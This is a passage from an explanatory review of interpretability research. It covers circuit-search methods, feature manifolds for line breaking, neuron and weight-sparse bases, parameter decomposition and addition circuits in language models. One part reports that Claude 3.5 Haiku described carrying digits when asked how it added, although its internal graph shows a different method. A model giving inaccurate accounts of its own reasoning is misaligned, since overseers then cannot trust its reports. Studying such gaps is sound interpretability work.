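These worst-case results rule out a method that is fast and correct for every network, but a trained language model might have some regular structure that makes its circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, since existing methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. This evidence is indirect, because a method can also fail on an easy problem.

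Researchers can also often solve large NP-complete problems in practice by translating them into satisfiability, a standard problem in logic for which good software exists. The translation works for questions about one input but not for sufficient circuits that must be right on every possible input. A circuit can therefore pass on a test set, but it is much harder to determine whether it holds in general, which is what most readers care about.

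Most researchers don't need the smallest circuit, since one with 30 heads is about as useful as one with 26. But the results mean that a fast search isn't guaranteed in general to find the smallest circuit, so researchers who describe a circuit as minimal need evidence for that particular circuit.

### What faster searches give up

Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, the edge-by-edge search of Conmy and colleagues, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find minimal ones in general. When two edges can replace each other, the search may remove whichever it tests first and must then keep the other. This would explain why small changes in the data lead to different circuits. The method is also slow, taking about 736 hours of GPU time to find the 75 Pythia circuits.

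Gradient attribution estimates the effect of every edge at once. For each edge, it multiplies the difference between the original and counterfactual activations by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. The estimate assumes the output changes linearly, which it often doesn't, so the variant EAP-IG averages the slope at several points between the two prompts.

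Both versions score each edge separately, so they can overlook backups or select edges that don't connect to one another. On the copying task in the four larger Pythia models, EAP-IG circuits of the same size as ACDC's kept 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's kept 79% to 99%. The overlap between the two methods' circuits ranged from 0.28 to 0.60 across the five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that a version of EAP-IG has the best average score on a benchmark of several tasks, so these results don't make EAP-IG worse in general.

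Methods that learn a mask, such as Edge Pruning, evaluate all the edges together. They give every edge an adjustable gate and use gradient descent to close as many gates as possible while keeping the circuit's output close to the full model's. This optimizes faithfulness directly, and researchers have used the approach on a model with 13 billion parameters. But the search can miss the best solution, and the number of gates becomes impractical with large dictionaries of features.

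Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, went further and gave up interventions. Their method, CircuitLasso, records the activations of all components on many prompts and predicts each component from earlier ones by linear regression. It looks for the table of weights A that minimises

‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ Σ|Aᵢⱼ|,

where X contains the recorded activations and Aᵢⱼ is the weight of component *i* in predicting component *j*. The second term pushes most weights to zero, and the edges that remain are the circuit.

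On 17 small transformers with known circuits, CircuitLasso got an average of 3.16 edges wrong and took 16 seconds, while EAP-IG got 2.98 wrong and took 49 seconds. About four fifths of CircuitLasso's errors were missing edges. These errors can be counted because each network has one correct circuit, which an ordinary language model may not have.

The regression finds activations that vary together, but these may not influence each other. In GPT-2 small, it linked a feature for hunger and thirst to a later feature for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues consider this link spurious and suspect it appears because the two kinds of word often occur in the same sentences. Changing the hunger feature and measuring the later one would test whether the first influences the second, but CircuitLasso skips such experiments to save time.

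## Would other building blocks give a shorter account?

A circuit search can only choose among the parts researchers supply. Most diagrams consist of attention heads, MLP layers or learned features. Some researchers suspect the diagrams grow so large because these are the wrong parts. They have tried four replacements: curves in activation space, the model's own neurons, the connections in models trained to have very few of them, and pieces of an ordinary model's weights.

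### Ten features on one curve

Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, so a model that continues such a text has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places at every width. The task is harder for a model than for a person because the tokens a model receives don't indicate their length in characters.

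In the main example, the text wraps at 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", would take up ten characters with the space before it and the full stop after it, so Haiku starts a new line. In the attribution graph, features for the position in the line and for the width of the previous line excite features for the distance from the limit. The distance features combine with features for "aluminum" to excite features that predict a line break.

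Across many texts, Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that track the position in the line. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges overlap so that about two features are active at a time. A diagram would normally show the features as separate nodes. But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150, six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. Within those six dimensions, the averages form a single twisting curve.

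Such a curve is a feature manifold, a continuous curve or surface in activation space along which a model represents a varying quantity. The ten features mark points along it, and interpolating between the two or three that are active closely reproduces all 150 averages. To test whether Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activations within the six dimensions with the average for a different count, and Haiku changed its prediction about the line break. Deleting those dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

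The curve is a compromise between two simpler encodings that would not have worked as well. Storing the count as distance along a single direction would either require very long vectors for high counts or put neighbouring counts too close together to distinguish. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use up 150 dimensions.

### Finding the end of the line by rotation

Haiku represents the width of the line with a second curve, at the newline tokens. A few attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, use their QK circuits to compare the two curves.

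A circle in two dimensions shows the principle. Suppose that a count of *i* characters is the point at angle θ*i*, and a line width of *k* is the point at angle θ*k*. If the head rotates the count forward by ε characters before comparing the points, its attention score is proportional to

cos(θ(k − i − ε)).

The score is highest when exactly ε characters remain, so that k − i = ε. With θ = 2° and ε = 5, a line of width 50 gives a score of 0.64 at the 20th character and 1 at the 45th. A line of width 100 gives its highest score at the 95th, so the same head works for any width. If the count and the width were two lengths along one direction, the score would be a multiple of i × k, which keeps rising as the line gets longer instead of peaking near the end.

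Haiku's actual curves span more dimensions than a circle does, which makes neighbouring counts easier to distinguish. Haiku also uses several boundary heads with different offsets. One head gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining, but the sum of three heads separates all the distances that matter.

In the last step, the model compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. Late in the model, these two quantities are represented in nearly perpendicular directions. When the model adds their vectors, a flat plane separates the sums for words that fit from the sums for words that don't, so the decision is linear. Gurnee and colleagues fitted such a plane to average activations and tested it on real data. It scored an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen position with a line break ranked above a randomly chosen position without one 91% of the time.

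### The complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues see the features and the curve as two descriptions of one computation. They think the feature graph may well be true, and that getting any true and understandable description is an achievement. But the graph breaks one quantity into many pieces, so a reader has to learn all the pieces and their interactions. Gurnee and colleagues call this needless effort a "complexity tax".

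For this part of the behaviour, a geometric description can be much shorter than the graph. If ten features mark each of the two curves, the graph of a boundary head has to cover 100 pairs of features, but a single rotation explains them all. In Olah's analogy between a network and a compiled program, the character count is a variable, and the ten features are ranges of its values.

The researchers needed the graph to find the geometry, though, because the features and QK attributions showed them where to look. They had first tried to understand line breaking with probes and interventions alone, and had made little progress. At that point they did not know that the model tracks line width separately from the character count, or that it stores the width only at newline tokens. Their first probes also looked for a quantity along a single direction. Such a probe can succeed without revealing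 the curve, since a linear fit predicts the character count very well (R² = 0.985).

This approach takes a lot of researchers' time and works best for known, continuous quantities. A program can label every token with its character count, which made it possible to average the activations and draw the curve. Nobody can label text this way for most abstract concepts. Gurnee and colleagues used only features for the steps that involve meaning, such as choosing the word "aluminum".

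Even within the line-breaking task, counting characters remained complicated. Five attention heads in the first layer produce a rough character count, and eleven heads across the first two layers produce a better one. The first-layer heads estimate the number of tokens since the last line break, multiply it by an average length of about four characters, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Gurnee and colleagues call this the most complicated mechanism they studied. They also did not work out how Haiku combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the line width.

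Their account did lead to a successful prediction about new text. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", a marker in files that record changes to code. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it, not just to the previous line break, and Haiku became much less likely to start a new line. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had a moderate effect, and the few very disruptive ones mostly looked like code.

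### Can neurons be the nodes after all?

The other alternatives replace the building blocks throughout the diagram, and the simplest is to return to neurons. A model's neurons need no extra training, and together they produce the MLP layer's output exactly, so a neuron graph needs no error nodes to account for failed reconstruction. Researchers had mostly given up on neurons because many seemed to respond to several unrelated things.

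In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues compared their transcoders with neurons, and the transcoders did better. But they counted a neuron as active only if its activation passed a threshold. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, object that this left out the most direct comparison, which would keep the tracing method and replace only the transcoder features with neurons. The objection matters because a neuron can affect the answer strongly despite a weak activation, or not at all despite a strong one.

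Arora and colleagues at Stanford and the research organisation Transluce made their own comparison of neurons and features in Llama-3.1-8B. The task was to match a verb to its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked neurons or features by their estimated effect on the answer, kept the top ones and replaced the rest with averages.

They found that earlier comparisons had used the wrong numbers. An MLP layer computes its neurons' activations and then mixes them to produce its output. Researchers had compared features with the coordinates of that output, each of which combines many neurons. Using the activations from before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a more accurate way of estimating effects, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, about as many nodes as the sparse autoencoders needed.

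Arora and colleagues looked for the most important connections among the top 1,000 neurons, which have up to 500,000 connections between them. They needed roughly 100,000 of these edges to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. That is too many to read in a diagram, although a list of 200 neurons is short enough to read.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. From the circuit's 257 neurons, they picked 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. On most of a set of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. This is strong evidence that single neurons can have a recognisable role. But their figure leaves out the other 234 neurons, and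 the researchers say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They developed the automated grouping method ADAG partly to deal with this problem.

### Goodfire's case for neurons

Goodfire made the strongest claims for neurons in the autumn of 2026. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. That evidence came from *Zoom In*, which Cammarata co-wrote, and was a circuit in InceptionV1 where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. If the network were storing the car feature there, later neurons should recover it from the combination of dog neurons. Cammarata says that none of them does, and that nobody has published a second circuit of the same kind.

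The essay offers a different explanation for neurons that seem to have several meanings. During training, a neuron may spread from one pattern to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original letters. The neuron's examples look unrelated only to someone who doesn't know the intermediate steps. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting their positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The essay calls its thesis a working hypothesis, and Cammarata notes that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job.

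Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed in November with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single function or one that mattered far more than the others. The researchers also had AI agents describe each neuron. In one of several tests of these descriptions, a judge model used them to distinguish passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

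These results make neurons much more credible as nodes than they were in 2023, when an automated OpenAI study found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But random text is an easy contrast, because most of it is unrelated to a given neuron. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

A small percentage of neurons can still be a large number. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons. If 7.8% of them mattered at each token, as in the Qwen model, that would be about 36,000 neurons, compared with an average of 235 active features in Haiku's dictionary. Far fewer neurons would matter for any one answer, such as the 257 in the Dallas circuit, but researchers would have to select them from a much larger set.

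The prompts could matter as much as the neurons. The forum author testingthewaters (2026) praised the work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* but asked how well the descriptions would work on unfamiliar text. The suggested tests include patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, nonsense, system prompts, and attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. People want explanations most in cases like these, and a description based on ordinary text might fail on them.

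Using neurons therefore removes the dictionary and its errors from the diagram, but doesn't make it much smaller. It also doesn't explain attention. Arora and colleagues froze the attention patterns when they estimated effects, as Ameisen and colleagues had done.

### Models trained to have small circuits

Researchers can train a model whose parts are easier to understand, instead of looking for better parts in an existing one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with small models that write Python code, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which made the model less likely to spread a concept across many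 coordinates.

They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a set level of performance with everything outside it fixed at its average value. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same overall prediction loss. The nodes were as small as single neurons and attention channels, and each edge was one weight.

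One task was to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit had 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and a second one is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. Unlike an attribution graph, this account explains why the head attends where it does, and its edges are weights that stay the same for every prompt.

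Another circuit decides whether to close one list or two. It marks each opening bracket and averages the marks over all earlier tokens. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but the same two among 40 tokens give only 0.05. The researchers could therefore predict that the circuit would treat a long list as less deeply nested than it is. The complete sparse model made this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

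Removing more weights from a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model wider improved the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of equal ability, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They suggest building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and looking in them for mechanisms that also appear in larger dense models.

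They also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with maps, called bridges, that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A second experiment, on code that should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These early results show that the two models represent some of the same information, but not that the dense model processes it with the same circuit.

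Weight-sparse training makes the graph smaller, at least for simple tasks. Gao and colleagues expect that complex behaviour in more capable models would still produce "extremely large and complicated circuits", because the nodes are so fine-grained. They also think advanced models might do some things in ways that have no simple description.

Setting most of a model's weights to zero may make the remaining ones possible to interpret individually. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained on their own, unlike the weights in dense models.

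### Splitting the weights of an ordinary model

Parameter decomposition aims to find readable pieces in the weights of a dense model without retraining it. A sparse autoencoder splits activations, which change with every input. Parameter decomposition splits a weight matrix W, which stays the same, into a sum of simple matrices:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term, called a subcomponent, measures how far the input points in the direction v and writes that amount in the direction u. A matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this kind, so the method searches for one that uses only a few subcomponents for any single input.

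*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reports that the first version needed too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings, and replaces it with a method that needs less compute. Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted that method to transformers and found pieces of GPT-2 small that correspond to concepts such as golf and basketball. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, April 2026) decomposes the attention and MLP weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, using a method called VPD, for adversarial parameter decomposition.

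VPD treats subcomponents as unimportant only if removing them in any combination, in whole or in part, preserves the model's output. Suppose that one subcomponent adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so an ordinary ablation test could make both look unimportant. But removing only one changes the logit by 3. Since nobody can try every combination, training samples some at random and searches for others that change the output the most.

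VPD ended up using about 10,000 subcomponents, with an average of 205 needed at each token. Bushnaq and colleagues also varied the number of subcomponents available to VPD from half to four times the original number. The number in use, which they counted somewhat differently in this test, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The transcoders they trained for comparison used almost all the extra features available to them. VPD therefore seems to avoid feature splitting.

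The decomposition also treats attention the same way as the MLP layers, and its subcomponents can extend over several heads. In one layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced that attention. A description of this pair can therefore replace a separate account for each head. According to Goodfire, where half of the researchers work, the decomposition also lets people edit the model's behaviour without training it.

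At 205 subcomponents per token, a 20-token prompt uses 4,100. That is close to the 4,700 feature nodes of a Haiku graph, even though the model decomposed here is far smaller. The VPD decomposition is also imperfect. With only the important subcomponents left, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 8% to 12% of its training. VPD lost less performance than transcoders with the same number of active parts, but it had no clear advantage when the researchers trained the methods for the same objectives.

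### Six parts or a hundred and fifty

One example shows how much a diagram's size can depend on the test. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents behind this prediction in two ways. They first required only that the selected subcomponents produce "her" with all the others removed. They then repeated the search under the stricter standard, which allowed the others to return at any strength.

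| Subcomponents selected | Probability of "her" with the others removed | With the others at random strengths | With the others at the most damaging strengths found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents form a diagram with two paths. One carries information that "princess" is female to the next token, and the other detects that "lost" is a verb that a pronoun may follow. These paths are also the strongest in the larger graph, so the small diagram is right about them. But it leaves out whatever keeps the rest of the model from producing other words. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects much research that finds circuits by switching off everything else.

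Arguably, no ordinary prompt would set the other subcomponents to their most damaging strengths, and Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete resistance to such attacks isn't necessarily desirable. But the small diagram also fails to explain why the model is unsure. It gives "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the model's own 0.586, and the larger graph's probability is also too high when the other subcomponents are removed.

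The larger graph is not a finished explanation either, because the researchers did not try to understand all 150 subcomponents. For "The prince lost", which differs from the first prompt by one word, they found a graph of 160, of which 95 appear at the same positions in the first graph. A reader who understood the first graph would still have 65 new nodes to learn.

### Weights in larger models

In a forum post also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Later results make this look optimistic. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) compared VPD with their own method, ASPD, on one weight matrix from each of three larger models. They gave a judge model four texts that activated a component and one that belonged to a different component, and it had to pick the odd one out,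 a test on which guessing would score 0.2.

| Model | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

On the two largest models, VPD's components were barely more coherent than chance. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method and covers only one matrix per model, so VPD could still work with better training, though nobody has shown this yet.

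ASPD learns features of the activations and components of the weights together. Each component belongs to one feature and is active only when that feature is. The components are also trained to reproduce the output of their own weight matrix, which is easier than training them to reproduce the model's final output many layers later. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their scheme, so splitting activations and splitting weights are less distinct than they seem.

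They got these results after dropping VPD's requirement that unimportant components be removable in any combination, which had mixed or negative effects in their tests. That requirement raised the number of subcomponents in the princess example from six to 150. A small circuit from ASPD could therefore leave out as much as the small princess diagram does.

Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 weight matrices in the layers of GPT-2 small, using 442,368 components, and returned to the circuit for Mary and John. In one of the S-inhibition heads, they found a query component and a key component that direct its attention to the repeated name. Removing the pair from the weights largely suppressed that attention. This partly explains why these heads attend where they do, which Wang and colleagues had not found out.

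It does so by adding parts inside the 26 heads. Some of these parts are less specific than the roles they should explain. In one induction head, a component responds to any token that follows a name, but the circuit needs a signal for the token after "John". Cao and colleagues found several other components that behave similarly and are only partly understood.

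## Would a complete diagram explain the computation?

If researchers solved every problem described so far, their diagram would have well-chosen parts, leave nothing out and match the model on every prompt, including the ones the model gets wrong. It would still only show which parts influence which others, and a reader could know all of those influences without knowing what the model is doing.

### One diagram, two functions

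A tiny network shows how this can happen. It has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each either 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b) and h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1).

The first neuron is active if at least one input is 1, and the second only if both are. The output neuron multiplies each signal by a weight, adds the results, and gives 1 if the total is above 0.5. The network computes AND with weights of 0.25 and 0.5, and XOR with weights of 1 and −2.

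| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | 0.25h₁ + 0.5h₂ | Answer (AND) | h₁ − 2h₂ | Answer (XOR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two networks look the same when drawn as nodes and arrows: each input feeds both hidden neurons, which feed the output. Ablation doesn't distinguish them either if the experimenter only records which neurons matter, because removing either hidden neuron from either network changes at least one answer.

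Defenders can fairly reply that real circuit diagrams contain more than this. Attribution graphs have signs and sizes on their edges and descriptions on their nodes. If h₁ were labeled "at least one" and h₂ "both", and the arrow from "both" were strongly negative, a reader could work out that the second network outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1.

But this works only if the reader knows the weights that apply to every input, and an attribution graph covers only one input. With output weights of 1 and −0.5, the same network computes OR instead of XOR. When a = 1 and b = 0, h₂ is inactive in both the OR and XOR networks, so it drops out of their graphs. Each graph is then a chain from a to h₁ to the output, with an edge of 1 at each step. The two graphs are identical, yet the networks give opposite answers when both inputs are 1.

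A full set of weights and thresholds determines what a network computes, so anyone can run the network to find its output. For a network with four possible inputs, that is enough of an explanation. A language model's weights determine its behaviour in the same way, but nobody has understood a large model just by having its weights. The reader still needs a shorter statement, such as "exactly one", that can be used to work out the answers to new inputs.

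### What philosophers require of a mechanism

Philosophers of science define a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised so that they produce or maintain some phenomenon. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that mechanistic interpretability deserves its name because it looks for explanations in terms of such mechanisms. These explanations show how causes produce a regular pattern of behaviour and what people could change to alter that behaviour.

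In a circuit diagram, the nodes are the entities and the edges show much of their organisation. The activities are harder to find. In the circuit for Mary and John, they appear in the names researchers gave the heads, such as "name mover", and not in the edges.

Williams and colleagues also point out that researchers use "feature" to mean both a pattern of activity inside the model (the vehicle) and what that pattern stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge (the content). Edges connect vehicles, so a strong edge between two directions in activation space makes sense to a reader only after someone has said that the first stands for Dallas and the second for Texas. A diagram therefore can't explain the computation well unless its labels are good.

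The neuroscientist David Marr proposed a related distinction in 1982. He held that one can explain a machine that processes information at three levels:

- The computational level covers what the machine computes and why that suits its purpose.
- The algorithmic level covers how it represents the information and what steps it takes.
- The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps.

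An abacus and a pocket calculator both add. They share the first level and differ on the other two.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies these levels to neural networks. The implementation consists of matrix multiplications and the chips that perform them. Researchers already know essentially everything about this level formally, but they lack the other two. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations that are "runnable", meaning precise enough to turn into a working program, and they want the program's steps to correspond to stages in the model. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate results match the model's activations at each layer.

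The second standard is much stricter, but some wrong explanations may still meet it, such as the cross-layer transcoder that skipped a step of the hand-built two-step network.

The two papers differ on what researchers are looking for. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, a network has one ideal explanation, which they call its ur-explanation, and the task is to extract it. Williams and colleagues reject the idea of a single true decomposition. In biology, they note, a firing neuron is a simple part of one mechanism and also the product of another, in which ion channels open and close. Researchers choose between these levels according to what they want to understand, predict or change.

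The many valid circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in small networks favour the second view. Still, a description at any level can be wrong. We can describe the XOR network by its neurons or by its truth table, but saying that it computes AND is wrong at both levels.

### A chip whose wiring was known

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a chip that people already understand, the MOS 6502, which ran Donkey Kong and Space Invaders. Hobbyists had mapped its roughly 3,500 transistors and the connections between them, so Jonas and Kording could simulate the whole chip and record everything in it.

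In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked which games would still start. Some transistors turned out to be necessary for only one game. These transistors do general jobs, such as adding two bits, that one game happened to need and the others didn't. A brain scientist with the same result might have concluded that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording also measured how the transistors' activity varied together and applied several other standard analyses. "What we extracted was so incredibly superficial," Jonas said, as quoted in *How Brain Scientists Forgot That Brains Have Owners*.

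An engineer would describe the 6502 as a hierarchy in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and registers, and these carry out the chip's instructions. Someone could work out this hierarchy from the wiring diagram, but the analyses did not find it.

The study's relevance to language models depends on the method used to explain them. Its choice of behaviours is open to criticism, because a game is software and the chip only executes instructions. An experimenter who fed the chip chosen instructions and watched what changed would have had a better chance of finding the adder. Wang and colleagues came closer to this approach when they built prompts that reversed the position signal and left the name signal unchanged. Lists of heads whose removal destroys a behaviour are much closer to the Donkey Kong experiment, and the study is a good reason to distrust them as explanations.

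Jonas and Kording accepted that a brain differs from a processor in many ways. Their comparison fits language models better in one respect, because researchers can record and alter every number in a model, as they could in the simulated chip. But that access was not enough to explain the chip's computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a related mistake in brain imaging, called reverse inference, in which researchers saw activity in a region and concluded that a person was using a particular mental function, although the region served several.

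### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Arithmetic is a fair test of what circuit diagrams can explain, because everyone agrees on what addition is and a researcher can check every case for numbers below 100. Ameisen and colleagues' graph for "36 + 59 =" shows how Haiku computes the last digit and the size of the sum along separate paths.

When the model adds 36 and 59, features on the last-digit path for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, some more precisely than others. For example, features for something near 36 and something near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The model then combines the last digit with the estimate. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, and from 88 to 97 that number is 95. The estimate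 can therefore be off by a few units without changing the answer, and the model never has to carry a 1.

When Anthropic's researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method and the one in the graph compute the same function and differ only at Marr's algorithmic level, so a correct answer of 95 doesn't show which one the model used. In this case, the graph revealed something that neither the model's answers nor its explanation did.

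Ameisen and colleagues could also say why the features for pairs of digits exist. They call them lookup table features, because they work like entries in a memorised addition table. One might expect the model to go straight from the two numbers to a feature for their sum, but a single feature can't do this. A feature adds up the input it gets from each number and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose that a "sum is 5" feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Write u for the input from the first number and v for the input from the second. Then

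[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)].

Both brackets on the left are above the threshold, so at least one bracket on the right must be too. The feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, which the lookup features provide. This argument explains why any network built this way needs such a step, rather than only showing that this model depends on one.

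### From one sum to ten thousand

Even so, the graph for 36 + 59 traces only one calculation. It shows what happens when the final digits are 6 and 9, but not when they are 7 and 8, and an algorithm has to cover both cases. To get from the trace to a general algorithm, researchers need connections that stay the same from prompt to prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues distinguish three ways one feature can influence another: directly through the residual stream, through attention heads, or through other features. Only the direct path has the same virtual weight on every prompt, so it can serve as a global weight.

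Read as they stand, these global weights are often misleading. Ameisen and colleagues looked at a feature in 18L that promotes the names of games, and many of its largest weights led to features with no clear relation to games. These are interference weights, which have no effect if the two features are never active together. One remedy is to multiply each weight V by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features occur together:

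adjusted weight = V × average(a(s) × a(t)) / average(a(t)),

where a(s) and a(t) are the activations of the source and the target, averaged over many texts. If V is 5 but the features never coincide, the adjusted weight is 0. If V is only 0.5 but the source's activation is 4 whenever the target is active, it is 2.

Many more of the game feature's top connections made sense after this adjustment. But the adjustment can also move a very small weight to the top of the list just because the two features it connects are often active in the same texts, so the ranking then reflects the texts as much as the network.

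For addition, the researchers used a cleaner remedy. They narrowed the subject by keeping only features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums. The resulting map is a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59, in which features for the numbers being added feed lookup features, which then feed features for the sum. This is strong evidence that the graph for 36 + 59 captured a general method, and it is the best example so far of a circuit diagram becoming something like an algorithm.

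The algorithm is unusual, though. Many of the features are rules of thumb that push the output towards any number with the right last digit or of roughly the right size. Almost none of them represents the full answer until the last layers. Nikankin and colleagues, who had earlier studied arithmetic in the neurons of other models, described a "bag of heuristics". Ameisen and colleagues found the connections between the heuristics, which form a graph, and they contrast what they found with "a coherent procedural program".

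A graph of heuristics can meet Marr's standard for an algorithm, since it specifies what the model represents and how it uses those representations. One can write it down in a few lines and run it. It also implies that if a model doing arithmetic gets the last digit right but its estimate of size is too far off, the answer should be wrong by exactly ten. Counting such errors would show whether the graph explains the model's failures, which many circuits don't explain.

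The global weights cover only the direct route along the residual stream and leave out how attention brings the two numbers to the equals sign. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside written sums. It is active in tables of astronomical measurements, where the model has to predict the minute at which an observation ends, and in references to scientific journals, where the volume number and the year before the journal's founding add up to the year of publication. When researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9 in one such reference, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. So the model uses the same part of the table for all these tasks, but what leads it to add in a journal reference is still unexplained.

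### Tables or rotations?

Kantamneni and Tegmark, working at the same time on open models, described addition differently. They first studied how a model represents whole numbers and found patterns with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On their account, the model adds using what they call the Clock algorithm, which represents each number as a set of angles, one on each of several dials, and adds two numbers by adding their angles.

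On a dial with a period of 10, the number 36 is at six tenths of a turn, or 216°, and 59 is at nine tenths, or 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is one and a half turns. The extra half turn is the position of 5, so the sum ends in 5. On a dial with a period of 100, the same numbers are at 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95. A slightly inaccurate reading of the second dial gives the sum's approximate size, and the first dial gives its last digit.

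Ameisen and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary, and their features look like precise and rough versions of the same method. Neither account covers everything. Periodic functions can't describe some of the important features, which respond to numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 9 or 95. Conversely, Ameisen and colleagues suspect that some less important features, which are roughly periodic and hard to interpret, are artefacts of how the dictionary divides a periodic representation. Many features may represent one geometric object, as with the character counts on a curve.

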